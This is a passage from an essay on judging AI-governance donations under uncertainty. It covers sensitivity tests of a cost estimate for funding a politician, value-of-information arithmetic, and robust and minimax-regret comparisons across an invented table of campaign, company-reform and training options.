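| Bores does no good outside Congress | $8.5 million |
| A vote costs $900 instead of $300 | $12.8 million |
| Bores improves Congress by 0.2% instead of 2% | $42.5 million |

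Only the last change makes the donation more expensive than the $26.7 million median for technical research. Testing one change at a time is quick, but it misses combinations. The other three changes together bring the donation's cost to about $46 million, although none of them reverses the choice alone.

An evaluator can also avoid relying on a single model. A comment on titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* quotes GiveWell, which treats estimated cost-effectiveness as its most important input but doesn't judge programmes on that alone. The commenter prefers several rough lines of evidence to one long calculation with a correction at the end. An error in one line then affects the conclusion less, as Wiblin said of the three rough criteria. However, outsiders can check a calculation more easily than an overall judgement, and an evaluator who weighs many factors informally can more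 easily favour a project they already like.

Before doing more research, a donor can estimate what the answer would be worth. Suppose a campaign has a 40% chance of being worth 10 units and is otherwise worth nothing, while training policy staff is worth 3 units for certain. The campaign is the better choice now, with an expected value of 4. A donor who could learn in advance whether it would work would fund it in the 40% of cases where it does and the training in the rest:

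0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 units

The information is worth at most 1.8 units, and less if the research could be wrong. It is worth nothing if the donor would fund the campaign whatever the research found. Waiting can also reduce a donation's effect, by about a fifth on Neyman's figures for a donor who missed launch day to do more research. The five to ten hours that Dickens suggested spending on the cost of a vote would be easy to justify for someone advising hundreds of donors, but less obviously so for one person giving $7,000.

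When people can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model, analysts use methods for decision-making under deep uncertainty. They build a model of the problem and run it under many combinations of assumptions, each representing a possible future. They look for options that do acceptably in most of these futures, rather than the best option in the most likely one, and for the conditions under which each option fails. In AI governance, the model might contain companies, regulators and voters who respond to each other. The invented example below uses only three futures.

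| | Politicians cooperate | Backlash | AGI arrives before the law takes effect | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a strict law | 14 | −4 | 1 | 3.7 | −4 |
| Safety reform at one company | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Training policy staff | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |

If the three futures are equally likely, the campaign has the highest expected value. The company reform would overtake it if the chance of cooperation dropped from 33% to 31% and the rest were split equally between the other two futures. Few people could defend a probability that precisely. The company reform is the only option worth at least 2 units in every future, and averaged across the three futures it is worth about 0.3 units less than the campaign.

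That sacrifice can be much larger, since a rule that excludes anything with a bad worst case would exclude most serious attempts to change a law. The answer also depends on what counts as robust. An analyst who instead minimises the largest regret, meaning the gap between an option and the best one in each future, would choose the campaign. Its largest gap is 7 units, against 11 for the company reform and 9 for training. Building a realistic model can take months, which may be reasonable for a government or a large foundation but rarely is for a small donor. And no model includes futures that nobody thought of, so DiGiovanni doesn't think calling a strategy robust answers his argument.

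These methods are often more useful for improving an option than for choosing one. Suppose the campaign's sponsors add a clause under which the law expires after five years unless legislators renew it. This might reduce the benefit from 14 to 11 units if politicians cooperate, and the harm from 4 units to 1 if there is a backlash. The average is unchanged, but the worst case is much less bad. The expiry date also gives some protection against unforeseen harms, provided someone notices them before the renewal vote.
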